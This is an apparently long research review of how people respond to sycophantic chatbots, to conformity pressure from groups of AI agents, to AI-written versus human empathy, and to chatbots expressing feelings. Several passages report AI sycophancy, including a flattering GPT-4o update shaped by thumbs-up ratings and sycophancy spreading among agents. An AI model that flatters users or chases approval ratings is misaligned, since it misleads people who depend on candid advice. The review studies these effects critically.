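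People did not tire of the affirmation over twelve sessions. In both the sycophantic and neutral groups, they felt slightly more understood over time, and the increase was steeper with the sycophantic AI, although neither system remembered earlier conversations. Any suspicion they had did not outweigh this feeling. One reason may be that Ibrahim and colleagues gave all their systems the same instructions on tone, so the sycophantic AI agreed with people without being much more effusive than the others. Sun and Wang's participants found this kind of agreement authentic.

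The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its real-world social contact, averaging 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The effect size (d) was 0.20, meaning the average person in the sycophantic group was less satisfied than about 58% of the neutral group. Both groups were fairly satisfied, and they spent about the same amount of time with other people.

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the sycophantic AI raised the standard by which people judged their friends. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by their AI, but in the sycophantic group this gap was only 0.13. The narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. However, the sycophantic group did not feel significantly less understood by other people than the neutral group did, so these direct ratings don't show that friends came to seem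 worse listeners.

The study can't show whether the sycophantic AI made people less satisfied than they would have been without an AI, because the researchers measured satisfaction in surveys during the trial and the group without an AI took only the first and last ones. The neutral AI may instead have increased satisfaction, for example by encouraging people to see a friend's side of things. Satisfaction was also an exploratory outcome. Two of the main outcomes, intellectual humility and feeling understood by other people, did not differ significantly between the sycophantic and neutral groups.

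Ibrahim and colleagues note that small effects can add up across hundreds of millions of users. That is true if the effects persist, but three weeks is too short to know whether they grow or fade. Ordinary use could have smaller effects, because their participants discussed situations in which agreement was particularly likely to be a mistake. It could also have larger effects, because people may use an AI for years and many systems now remember what users tell them.

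### What people choose when they can compare

In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation about a personal problem with each of three unlabelled systems. They then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6%, well above the third expected by chance. The counts for the other two systems, inferred from the published statistics, were 125 and 102, so neither was a clear second favourite.

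People who chose the sycophantic AI were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easier to talk to than the challenging one, but no more likely than others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging AI more often called its advice the most objective. People who prefer affirmation therefore don't seem to be mistaking it for better advice, as they might if they could not recognise sycophancy at all.

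This study is the best evidence that people choose sycophancy, because participants tried the alternatives and compared them directly. But they could not choose an ordinary chatbot, and the neutral AI lacked the usual validating language. The result therefore shows that most people preferred affirmation to having it removed, but not that they wanted more of it than they already get.

Two studies, one by Naveed and Fain and the other by Hall and Hart, did include an ordinary chatbot, and neither found that people clearly preferred a more sycophantic one. But each participant used only one system, and might have noticed a difference after trying two. In Naveed and Fain's study, the ordinary assistant already averaged 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust, which left little room for a sycophantic one to score higher. With about 50 people per persona, that study could also have missed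 a modest difference in either direction.

These results are compatible if ordinary chatbots already provide about as much validation as people enjoy. Removing it makes a chatbot less popular, while adding a little more makes no noticeable difference and adding a lot can reduce trust. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more flattering, and began to withdraw it three days later. Lee reports that one cause was a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tended to favour agreeable replies. Users who reward agreement in individual replies can evidently help produce a system that its maker considers too sycophantic. However, the company made the decision to withdraw the update, so the withdrawal is only indirect evidence of what users wanted.

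It is also unclear whether people dislike disagreement itself or the way chatbots usually express it. Naveed and Fain told their objective persona to be respectful, but people still rated it as less respectful than the others, and the study did not vary tone and agreement separately. Sun and Wang did, and their chatbot that complimented users but kept presenting both sides seemed about as authentic as the one that was neutral in tone but yielded to users' views. Thirteen participants also said they appreciated a chatbot that acknowledged their view and then challenged it.

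## Agreement from several machines at once

Someone who suspects a chatbot of flattery can ask other chatbots the same question. If they all agree, their answer seems more likely to be right, and it may also be harder to reject. Treating the fact that others hold a view as a reason to hold it is called social proof. Psychologists distinguish informational influence, where people follow a group because its members may know better, from normative influence, where they follow it because standing apart is unpleasant. It isn't obvious that a group of chatbots has either kind of influence, since they may all draw on the same knowledge and can't really shun anyone.

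### The human reference

In 1951 the psychologist Solomon Asch asked volunteers which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but everyone else in each volunteer's group was working for Asch and gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 trials. Volunteers went along with them on about a third of those trials, and roughly three-quarters did so at least once.

*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, a 2026 text that retells the experiment, reports that the error rate rose from 2.8% against one opponent to 12.8% against two and 33.3% against three, then levelled off. A single ally who gave the right answer weakened the pressure. Conformity also depended on who the others were. In an experiment by Abrams and colleagues (1990), which *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) describes, public conformity was 58% when the majority belonged to the participant's own group and 8% when it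 belonged to another.

Psychologists usually treat Asch's result as normative influence because anyone could see the right answer. Muzafer Sherif's experiments in the 1930s are the standard example of informational influence. A still point of light in a dark room appears to move, and Sherif's participants shifted their estimates of how far it moved towards the group's average. When another researcher repeated the study and tested people alone 28 days later, they still gave the group's answer, so they had probably come to believe it.

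### One human against one AI

Riva, Aureli and Silvestrini (2022), in *Social influences in the digital era*, tested informational influence by making a human and an AI compete. In the first of two experiments, 156 people saw between 138 and 288 white dots for seven seconds and estimated how many there were. Before answering, they saw one estimate labelled "human being" and another labelled as an AI's. The researchers had invented both estimates, one 15% too high and the other 15% too low, and swapped the labels for half the participants.

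People's answers were closer to the AI's than to the human's, differing by an average of 26% of the participant's own estimate compared with 31% (d = 0.20). When participants later judged the same pictures without help, those who had seen a high estimate from the AI had raised their original answers by 35 dots on average, and those who had seen a low one by 16. The influence therefore outlasted the advice, as it did in the repeat of Sherif's study. When asked which source was more accurate, 121 people chose the AI and 21 chose the human, although the two were equally wrong.

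The task in the second experiment had no right answer. Another 102 people saw dreamlike pictures from a card game and placed each on an 11-point scale between two concepts, one supposedly suggested by a human and the other by an AI. This time they leaned towards the human's concept (d = 0.23), but only by about a quarter of a point from the middle of the scale.

Both effects are small. Because the two sources appeared side by side, the results show which one people preferred, but not how much either would have influenced them alone. Riva and colleagues also warned that the preference for humans on subjective questions might not last as AI improved. They did this work before chatbots that could discuss a picture were common.

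### Robots in the room

Robot experiments come closer to Asch's design because the participant faces a group, but their results conflict. According to *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), Brandstetter and colleagues repeated Asch's experiment with robots and found no significant conformity, while Salomons and colleagues found conformity in a different version. Vollmer and colleagues (2018) found that children conformed to a group of robots and adults did not.

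Riva and colleagues suggest that differences between tasks explain much of the conflict. Adults have tended to ignore robots when the right answer was clear and to follow them when it was not, as with the ambiguous pictures Salomons and colleagues used. This would make sense if adults treat robots as a source of information but don't much mind disagreeing with them. Children may mind more, or may assume that robots know best.

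The explanation probably isn't complete. In *Adults still can't resist*, Qin and colleagues (2022) argued that a social robot can produce normative conformity too. There is also little direct comparison with human groups. In one exception, Beckner and colleagues (2016) asked people to form the past tense of English verbs and found that participants conformed to humans but not to humanoid robots.

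### Bots with faces and nicknames

*Social Conformity to Bots* (2026) reports a 2022 experiment in which 72 students in Heidelberg took a quiz twice, first alone and then after seeing the answers of three bots. The instructions stated plainly that these were bots, with about the judgement of average people. The bots did little besides answer, though each had a nickname and a computer-generated photograph of a face.

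On general-knowledge questions, where students earned money for correct answers, the conformity score was 63.4%. This score is the share of possible switches to the bots' answer that students made, minus the share of possible switches away from it. On six questions about economic policy, students moved 22.9% of the way to the bots' position. Students who had done worse in the first round conformed more, which is consistent with informational influence.

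No group took the quiz twice without bots, so some students may have changed their answers for other reasons. Random changes are unlikely to explain the results, though. On the quiz, switches away from the bots' answer would have lowered the conformity score. On policy questions, the bots pushed some students towards the opposite view and others towards a more extreme version of their own. The two groups conformed to a similar degree. If students had just drifted towards the middle of the scale, only the first group would have appeared to conform.

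The 63.4% is not evidence that bots are more persuasive than Asch's confederates, because a student who doesn't know the answer to a quiz question has good reason to copy, whereas Asch's volunteers could see that the group was wrong. The change in students' answers on policy is more surprising, because the bots offered no arguments. Students may have wanted to fit in, or those who were unsure may have thought the bots knew something about economics. When students later described the others in their group, 90% did not call them bots, so they may have forgotten the label.

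### The same arguments from more agents

*Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether several AI agents persuade people more than one does when the arguments are the same. About 93 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. The agents took one side on both topics, so that they agreed with the participant on one and disagreed on the other. Either a single agent made all the arguments or several agents took turns making the same ones, so a larger group could not be more persuasive simply by making more good points.

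When the agents disagreed with them, people who faced three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a 6-point scale, while those who faced one moved 0.16 points away (d ≈ 0.7). Five agents did not shift people significantly more than one, which Song and colleagues attribute to reactance. However, *The More, The Stronger* (2025) reports that five agents changed people's opinions of two paintings more than one agent did.

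Song and colleagues conclude that groups of agents exert normative influence, or pressure to conform, but not informational influence. People felt more pressure to agree with five agents than with one. The share who mentioned pressure in their written comments rose from 3% with one agent to 12% with three and 20% with five. One participant described the experience as "kinda like mean girls but with AI". Larger groups did not make the arguments seem more convincing.

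Three features of the study weaken this conclusion. A sample question on informational influence asked whether the agents' opinion had influenced the participant's decision, and someone could answer yes because they had been persuaded or because they had felt pressured. A host agent also announced when the others agreed, and two participants said this made them feel left out. Finally, the five-agent group was about seven years younger on average than the other groups, and younger people in that group tended to report more pressure.

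These results may only seem to conflict with the Heidelberg quiz because the questions were different. Song and colleagues asked about matters of opinion on which people had already heard the arguments, so one more opinion gave them little new information. A student trying to remember a capital city can learn more from other people's answers.

### Outward agreement and changed belief

Psychologists call it compliance when a person agrees with a group in public but privately keeps their own view, and conversion when their private view changes. The psychologist Serge Moscovici argued that majorities mostly produce compliance, while a consistent minority makes people reconsider their view and can convert them.

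Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, tested this idea with 127 people and three agents running on GPT-4o. In the majority condition, all three agents opposed the participant. In the minority condition, one opposed and two supported them. In the third condition, one agent opposed the participant at first, and the other two changed sides in the third and fourth rounds. Participants discussed a question of values, such as whether customers must always tip, and a factual claim, such as whether koalas belong to the bear family. They rated their opinion from −50 to +50 at the start and after each of four rounds.

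Opinions on questions of values moved little in any condition. The table shows the results for factual claims. Its first two columns are averages over the four rounds, calculated from the published regression coefficients.

| Agents' positions | Average movement in either direction | Net movement towards the opposing side | Changed sides at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three opposed | 31 points | 12 points | 46% |
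| One opposed, two supported | 24 points | 13 points | 26% |
| Opposition spread from one to three | 18 points | 3 points | 37% |

Three opponents unsettled people's views most, but some participants hardened their original view or went back and forth. As a result, the net movement towards the opposing side was about the same as with one opponent. The differences in net movement and in how often people changed sides were not statistically reliable.

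Most of the gap between the spreading-opposition and minority conditions must be due to chance, because it was already there in the first two rounds, when the conditions were identical. The low figures for spreading opposition therefore don't show that watching agents change their minds makes people resist. The larger movement under a majority could come from the number of opposing agents or from their arguments, since three agents can make more counterarguments than one and Lee and Lee, unlike Song and colleagues, did not hold the arguments constant.

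To separate compliance from conversion, Lee and Lee asked participants whether social pressure had made them give answers that differed from their beliefs, and whether their beliefs had changed. Neither measure differed reliably between conditions. Ratings averaged 4.6 for changed belief and only 2.2 for compliance, so participants mostly did not think they had given in. However, people may not notice or admit that they have yielded, and unlike the repeat of Sherif's study, this one did not test participants again later. Moscovici's idea therefore remains unproven for AI agents.

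People trusted the agents about 1.2 points more on a 7-point scale when only one opposed them than when all three did. They rated the dissenting agent nearly as highly as the other two, so having two agents on their side doesn't fully explain the difference. Some participants found unanimity suspicious, and one wrote that it "looked coordinated or scripted".

### Whether several agents are several sources

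That participant had a point, because one model had produced all three voices. Asch's confederates weren't independent either, since they followed one plan, but his volunteers had no reason to suspect it. Song and colleagues note that anyone can set up many agents on the same data, so the number that agree may have nothing to do with accuracy.

Suppose a woman has no idea whether a claim is true, and asks three advisers who are each right 80% of the time. If the first says it is true, the odds become 4 to 1, or 80%. Each independent adviser who agrees multiplies the odds by four, so agreement from all three makes them 64 to 1, or 98.5%. If the three are copies that always give the same answer, she should stay at 80% after hearing from all of them.

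Usually she won't know whether the advisers are copies or independent. If the two are equally likely, the probability that all three endorse a true claim is ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.8³ = 0.656, and the probability that all three endorse a false one is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.2³ = 0.104. The ratio gives odds of 6.3 to 1 that the claim is true, or a probability of about 86%.

| Advisers who all say "true" | Independent | Even chance of being copies | Certainly copies |
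|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 86.3% | 80% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 84.9% | 80% |

In the middle column, five advisers are slightly less convincing than three. Copies always agree, but five independent advisers would all be right only about a third of the time, so unanimity among five is a stronger sign of copying than unanimity among three. This is another possible reason why five agents did not persuade Song and colleagues' participants more than three did, although the study was too small to distinguish this explanation from reactance or chance.

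When advisers estimate a number, such as how many dots are in a picture, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, the average of n estimates is as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, three advisers are equivalent to 1.5 independent advisers, and five are equivalent to 1.67. At that correlation, no number of advisers is equivalent to more than two independent ones.

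Agents that share a model are somewhere between copies and independent advisers. Their answers vary between runs, so asking several times can catch a random error, but not a mistake the model makes consistently. Using models from different companies should help, though they may share errors if they were trained on similar text.

Someone who describes a quarrel to five unrelated chatbots still gives them all the same one-sided account. If each chatbot tends to side with its user, their agreement is weak evidence of who was right. Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Too Polite to Disagree* that when agents talk to each other, sycophancy can spread from one to the next, amplifying errors and suppressing useful disagreement.

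A shared source does not make an argument worse. If three agents give three different reasons, each reason deserves the same weight it would have had from a single agent. But the user should discount the extra confidence that comes from the number of agents that agree.

Users can only do this if they know what the agents have in common. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), a shorter paper on the same experiment, proposes that interfaces show whether agents share tools, memory or sources, and point out when they are reusing the same evidence. This could correct a mistaken belief that several experts have reached the same answer independently. It might do less to relieve the discomfort of being outnumbered, which Song and colleagues' participants reported even though they knew that all the others in the discussion were AIs.

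## Sympathy and empathy under a human or an AI label

People who are grieving or humiliated often want someone to understand what happened and be sorry about it, rather than judge it, and many now turn to AI for this. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* cites surveys in which nearly a quarter of American adults had used AI for emotional support or mental health advice.

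In the same article, the psychologist Mark Davis complains that everyone defines empathy differently. He and his colleagues want researchers to name its parts instead: perspective taking (the cognitive side), vicarious affect (the affective side) and sympathy, which includes a wish to relieve the other person's suffering.

A reply to someone whose father has died might show perspective taking ("You must have been dreading that phone call"), claim a shared feeling ("my heart sank when I read this") and express sympathy ("I hope tonight is a little easier"). The last two need a speaker who can feel and care, so learning that a machine wrote the reply should weaken them the most, however good the wording is.

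### AI replies compared with trained listeners

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 people. Participants read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply by GPT-4 and one by a human, and rated how compassionate each reply was from 1 to 5. Some of the human replies came from the best five of ten online participants, and others from five volunteers trained to answer calls at a Toronto crisis line. In two of the experiments, half the participants were shown whether an AI or a human had written each reply.

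| Human writers | AI's lead without labels | AI's lead with true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Selected online participants | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Crisis-line volunteers | 0.83 | 0.38 |

Labeling the replies accurately cut the AI's lead by more than half, but people still rated replies they knew came from an AI as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders. The lead was larger for bad experiences than for good ones.

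The comparison probably understates what crisis responders can do. They trained for telephone calls, where they can ask questions and listen, but here each wrote one reply to a stranger's paragraph. Their replies seemed no more compassionate than those of the selected amateurs, so the task may not have drawn on their training. The raters were also onlookers who did not need comfort.

In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) had participants describe a complicated situation in their own lives and later read a reply written by either another person or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot. Participants reported feeling more heard after reading the AI's replies than after reading the human ones. The researchers matched the AI's replies to the human ones in length, according to cjleelab's *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean course page that describes the procedure. This matters because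 a longer reply can seem more attentive whatever it contains.

*AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviewed this research. All 19 effect sizes in its meta-analysis favoured the AI's wording, by an average of about half a standard deviation (g = 0.54).

### What the AI replies contain

Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, studied the wording of replies to find out why readers rate those from AI as more empathic. For 101 Reddit posts, they collected replies from three language models and from people with a background in psychology. They then marked every phrase that used one of ten tactics, such as paraphrasing, validating a feeling or giving advice. Readers again rated the models' replies as more empathic than the people's (d ≈ 0.4).

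Most of the models' replies restated what the person had said and validated the feeling, sometimes added sympathy or encouragement, then moved on to advice and information. This pattern matched 88% to 92% of the models' replies and 61% of the human ones. The models seldom asked a question and never mentioned an experience of their own, while 17% of the human writers mentioned one. In a second study, 68% of the top-rated Reddit comments included a personal experience.

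Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, compares this to the wisdom of the crowd, in which the average of many people's guesses is more accurate than most single guesses. He thinks a language model averages the consoling words of many people, which removes any one person's clumsiness. If he is right, the AI leads mainly because ordinary human replies are uneven in quality, and its lead should shrink when researchers pick good human writers.

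A person who reads only one such reply can't tell that it follows a template. A regular user might notice, although people in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study felt more understood by their AI over time.

### The same words under two names

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people described emotional situations of their own and received replies. An AI wrote all the replies, which kept the quality of the wording constant, but the researchers attributed some to a human and others to an AI. People found the replies labelled as human more empathic and supportive, and had more positive and fewer negative feelings after reading them. The effect held for short and long replies, quick and slow ones, and different language models. It came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling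 and care.

Some participants who were told that a human had written their reply suspected, without any prompting, that the person had used AI, and they rated the reply as less empathic. Their suspicion may have lowered the rating, or they may have suspected AI because they found the reply hollow.

Yin and colleagues likewise found that an AI label made recipients feel less heard. When AI and human replies were both labelled truthfully, people felt about equally heard by either, because the AI's better wording roughly offset the negative effect of its label.

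In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), about 350 people in each group read medical advice labeled as coming from a human, an AI, or a human working with an AI. They rated the advice as more empathic under the human label than under the AI label (d = 0.27), a difference about half the size of the average advantage of AI wording. Advice labeled as coming from a human working with an AI was rated no more empathic than advice labeled as coming from an AI alone.

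Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, had 641 people rate advice for a friend whose relationship might be ending. The label had no statistically significant effect on any of the four ratings, but an effect this small is easy to miss at the strict threshold they used (p < 0.01). All eight averages they report were lower under the AI label than under the human one, by 0.04 to 0.22 points out of 5. They had also chosen the texts that sounded most human, which may have made the AI label less believable.

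Whatever the label, readers rated AI advice above human advice on some parts of empathy. They judged its writer better at detecting the friend's emotional state (d = 0.50) and more motivated to engage with the friend (d = 0.34), but no more likely to have felt or lived through something similar.

### Closeness and the reader's own effort

A label can also change how readers behave. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026), Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues had 492 German students exchange answers with a partner using the Fast Friends Procedure, in which strangers take turns answering personal questions to grow closer. The students believed the exchange was live, but the researchers had collected the partners' answers beforehand. Some came from real students and others from Google's PaLM 2, which the researchers had told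 to invent six students and answer as them.

Afterwards, participants rated their closeness to the partner from 1 to 9. The table shows the average ratings for emotional topics, such as a most treasured memory. The averages under the AI label are calculated from the published results.

| Who wrote the answers | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Human students | 3.85 | 3.7 |
| AI | 4.48 | 3.7 |

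When answers were labelled as human, students felt closer to the AI than to real people, probably because the AI's answers contained more words about the self, emotions and relationships. This advantage disappeared when answers were labelled as AI. The paper's full title says that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", which overstates the evidence because the interaction between author and label was not significant (p = 0.155). The main effect of the label was significant but small (d ≈ 0.25).

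If the label did lower readers' opinion of the AI's answers more, a simple explanation is that a language model has to invent a treasured memory, while a student may be describing a real one. Learning the source therefore changes what readers think of the content as well as the speaker.

The AI label also made participants put in less effort. They wrote an average of 182 words when they thought their partner was an AI and 198 when they thought it was a human. People who wrote more felt closer to their partner (a correlation of 0.26). The procedure creates closeness through mutual disclosure, so participants who hold back may feel less close to their partner even if the partner's answers are good.

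Shorter answers can explain only part of the label effect. The label shortened answers by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Even if answer length correlated with closeness entirely because writing less reduces closeness, this would lower closeness by only about 0.06 standard deviations, roughly a quarter of the label's total effect. The true share could be larger, because word count is a crude measure of effort, or smaller, because people who already feel distant from a partner have less reason to write. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, participants wrote their accounts before they saw any label, so the label can't have made them feel less heard by shortening their accounts, though it may have made them read the reply less attentively.

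Nobody in the AI-label group was forced to give up either. Their closeness still rose by about one point over the conversation, compared with 1.2 points in the human-label group.

### Choosing a human and rating the AI higher

Outside experiments, people usually know whether they are turning to a person or a chatbot, and they can choose. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) gave participants that choice in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. In three studies, participants imagined a series of events, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. For each event, they chose a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI" and read a reply that actually came from that source. In the fourth study, they described events from their own lives and received replies written for them.

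| Human writers | Chose the human | AI's lead in ratings (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Research assistants (152 participants) | 57% | 0.89 |
| Research assistants (196 participants) | 58% | 0.84 |
| Selected writers and crisis responders (195 participants) | 62% | 0.21 |
| Online participants, replying to real events (148 participants) | 58% | 0.26 |

The ratings in the table measure how heard people felt, except in the first study, which used a broader quality score. People chose a human more often than expected by chance in every study, but when they chose the AI, they rated its replies more highly.

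The preference for humans was mild. In the first and last studies, about a quarter of participants chose the AI most of the time. Some may have switched between the decks out of curiosity, which would pull the percentages towards 50. Preferences can be stronger when the reply matters more, and Festor and colleagues note that Rubin's participants were willing to wait much longer for a human reply when an AI could answer at once.

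The AI's lead in ratings may also be inflated, because people rated only replies from the source they had picked, and they may have picked the AI for events they expected it to handle well. The lead was much smaller against selected writers than against research assistants, as Thornton's explanation predicts.

The two measures need not conflict, although Wenger and colleagues call the pattern a paradox. People rate the reply itself, but they may choose a human partly because they want another person to know what happened. Similarly, many people would rather have a clumsy card from a colleague than an elegant one from a company. Consistent with this, the AI's replies did not reliably feel more authentic than those of good human writers or make people feel more connected to their author.

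### Comfort from something that doesn't judge

*Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) argues for AI support on the grounds that telling another person about a humiliation can be humiliating too. In a pilot survey, 199 people expected AI to have much less capacity for empathy than humans (2.69 against 6.41 out of 7), but also much less capacity to judge people negatively (3.76 against 6.20). Six studies with 3,341 people then tested how these expectations affect support after minor upsets.

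In the first study, 600 people imagined arriving late for work and heard a recording of a rude supervisor. They wrote about it to a coworker or an AI system, and everyone then heard the same recorded message of support. Those who thought it came from an AI were less anxious (d = 0.57), less stressed (d = 0.37) and less afraid that the supporter thought badly of them (d = 0.44). A second study with 1,099 people found similar but smaller differences, whether the supposed human was a coworker or a stranger at a support hotline.

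These label effects are the opposite of what Rubin and colleagues found. One reason may be the situation, since a person who has just been scolded has more cause to fear judgement than someone describing a loss. The studies also measured different outcomes, and someone can find a message less empathic and still be calmer after it.

In the third study, 448 people described a bad encounter from their own lives and received one message from either a person or GPT-3.5. Those who heard from the AI again feared judgement less (1.39 against 1.74 out of 5), but the two groups' mood, anxiety and stress did not differ significantly. Raveendhran and Foulk report an indirect effect, in which the AI reduced fear and less fearful people felt better. But the overall result matters more to someone who wants comfort, and it was about the same from either source. Fear was already low with a human, so there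 was little to gain by reducing it.

The last three studies concerned expectations. In one, 499 people chatted with the same GPT-4o chatbot, which the researchers described to half of them as a hotline worker. On a scale where 50 meant "as empathetic as I expected", the average was 71.9 under the AI label and 65.5 under the human one. Because the scale measures empathy relative to expectations, the higher score doesn't show that people found the AI more empathic. Suppose people expect 3 out of 7 from an AI and 6 from a human, then rate the same conversation 5 under the AI label and 6.5 under the human label. The AI exceeds expectations by 2 points and the human by only half a point, but the rating is still higher under the human label. The result is therefore compatible with Rubin and colleagues' finding.

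Another of these studies is harder to reconcile with it. Among 294 people who used the same chatbot, those who knew it was an AI thought its support would be more effective than did those who were told it was a hotline worker (3.00 against 2.59, d = 0.33). The second group may have noticed that the replies came from a machine and felt deceived, which would fit Rubin and colleagues' finding about suspicion. In the final study, with 401 people and real human supporters, AI and human support seemed about equally effective.

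An advantage may not last if it depends on low expectations. People who come to expect empathy from chatbots will be harder to surprise, and a system that seems more human may also seem more likely to judge them.

### Why the label might matter

The most obvious explanation for the lower ratings under an AI label is that people see no feeling behind the words. This fits Rubin and colleagues' finding that the label mattered most for replies about shared feeling and care, since an AI can understand a problem without feeling anything. Festor and colleagues' averages don't show this pattern. When an AI had written the advice, the AI label lowered ratings of cognitive empathy by 0.20 points and of emotional empathy by 0.11, though neither difference was reliable. Their participants judged advice to an imaginary friend, and may have cared less than Rubin's did whether anyone felt for the person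 in trouble.

Another explanation is that an AI gives up nothing to offer sympathy. A friend who stays on the phone until two in the morning gives up sleep, which is evidence of how much the caller matters. This could explain why perceived empathy fell as much for advice from a human with AI help as for advice from an AI alone. The human could still feel concern, but had apparently put in less effort.

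Wenger and colleagues' results support only half of this explanation. Participants rated replies as more empathic when they seemed to have taken more effort, and the relationship was stronger for human replies. In the second study, each extra point of perceived effort was associated with an increase in perceived empathy of 1.00 point for human replies and 0.59 points for AI replies. But participants thought that the AI had put in more effort than the humans. They may have been rating how thorough the reply looked, or answering as though the AI were a person. Either way, we would not expect these ratings from people who believed that AI sympathy was effortless.

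People may also value an AI's sympathy less because the AI doesn't choose to care. Sympathy from a person who could have changed the subject shows that they thought the trouble deserved attention, but sympathy from a chatbot that consoles everyone doesn't show this.

None of these experiments varied choice separately from feeling and effort. Raveendhran and Foulk's second study came closest by comparing a coworker with a hotline worker, whose job is to give support. People were no calmer after hearing from the coworker, but the study didn't measure whether the coworker seemed to care more. A better test would give everyone the same message from a human and vary whether they were told the writer had volunteered, been paid or been instructed to reply. If the message seemed more empathic when it came from a volunteer, that would show that choice matters even when the speaker certainly has feelings.

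### The dispute over its value

Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argued in 2023 that AI will never convey the essence of human empathy. As Wenger and colleagues summarise this position, an AI can't share anyone's experience and has no real motivation to relieve their suffering, while human empathy is valuable partly because the effort it takes signals that the recipient matters. Perry, who worked on the Rubin study, allows that AI may help support services reach more people. But she says in BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025) that "people still want the human touch" in moments that need deep emotional connection.

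Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, defends AI empathy. *In praise of empathic AI* describes his work on the question with Paul Bloom, Daryl Cameron and Jason D'Cruz, with whom he had previously disagreed about empathy. They judge empathy by what it does for the recipient. An AI doesn't grow tired of other people's troubles or avoid them, gives consistent replies, and is available to people who have nobody else to ask.

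Perry and Inzlicht mostly agree on the data but disagree about what the data imply. Both co-wrote the review by Ong and colleagues, which reports that people rate AI wording higher, that the AI label lowers ratings, and that people prefer human empathy.

The choices people made in Wenger and colleagues' studies support Perry's claim that people want empathy from humans. The label effect also suggests that part of the comfort comes from believing that somebody cares. If so, an AI can provide that part only by misleading people about what it is. However, the label reduced the benefit of AI replies without removing it. People who knew an AI had written the replies still found them compassionate and felt closer to the AI, as Inzlicht would expect.

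Defenders of AI can reply that people still rate responses labelled as AI lower out of prejudice, which may fade as they get used to the technology. Those who agree with Perry can answer that the lower ratings are correct, since no one is actually concerned when an AI expresses sympathy. Ratings can't settle the dispute, because both sides expect the same ratings and disagree about whether they are justified.

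Part of the dispute is about consequences, which researchers could test. Ong says that empathy between people builds relationships they can rely on later. A neighbour who is sorry about a diagnosis may also drive the patient to hospital, but a chatbot's sympathy does not predict any such help. Molly Crockett of Princeton University is among those who call human empathy "thick" and the chatbot's version "thin". In medicine, *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) describes the argument that patients must sense real feeling in a carer to get the health benefits that studies have linked to empathy. Researchers could check this by tracking patients' recovery, but none of these comparisons of AI and human replies did so.

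The answer also depends on who would otherwise have replied. Almost all the human writers in these experiments were strangers, and many spent a few minutes on a task for pay or course credit. So the results are a poor guide to whether a chatbot can replace a close friend. They are more relevant to someone whose alternative is an online forum, and they probably understate AI's value to someone who would otherwise get no reply.

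## Machines that express feelings of their own

Chatbots also claim to have feelings, as in "I'm delighted to help" or "please don't leave, I need you". These claims can change how people feel and act, even when people doubt them.

### Two ways an expressed feeling affects other people

The psychologist Gerben van Kleef calls his account of how expressed emotions affect observers "emotions as social information." *The Social Effects of Emotions*, a research review by van Kleef and Côté (2021), describes two routes. On the affective route, observers respond with a feeling of their own, as when customers catch a waiter's good mood. On the inferential route, they work out what the emotion implies. If a buyer gets angry at an offer, the seller may infer that the buyer won't go much higher, and lower the price to save the deal.

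The two routes can have opposite effects, because the buyer's anger may also make the seller angry and so less willing to give way. According to the theory, inference matters more when observers consider the emotion appropriate and are able and motivated to think carefully. Otherwise, their own feelings matter more.

Neither route requires the speaker to feel anything. Van Kleef and Côté define an emotional expression as a display that suggests an emotion, whether or not the person has it. Some psychologists argue that faces signal what people intend rather than what they feel. If so, a machine's expression could be informative as long as it predicted what the machine would do next. The theory also holds that words and emojis affect observers much as faces do, so a chatbot's lack of a face should not matter much.

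Choi, de Melo and colleagues (2014), in *Physiological evidence for a dual process model*, measured players' skin conductance and heart rate during cooperation games with computer characters whose faces showed emotion. Players' decisions were influenced both by their emotional reactions to the expressions and by what they inferred from them. Which had more influence depended partly on how physiologically reactive the player was.

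### Cheerful customer service

Companies often train service staff to sound pleased, because it improves customers' ratings. Han, Yin and Zhang (2022), in *Bots with Feelings*, tested whether this also works for chatbots. In their first experiment, 155 people sought help with an item missing from an order. The agent was either a human or a bot, and either cheerful or neutral. McGill University's *Bots with feelings* illustrates the difference in wording with "I am delighted to handle your request today!" and "I am handling your request today."

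Cheerfulness improved service ratings when the agent was human but had no detectable effect when it was a bot. With about 39 people in each group, the experiment had only about a 60% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, so cheerful bots may still have helped a little. The wording can't have been the problem, since it worked for the human agent.

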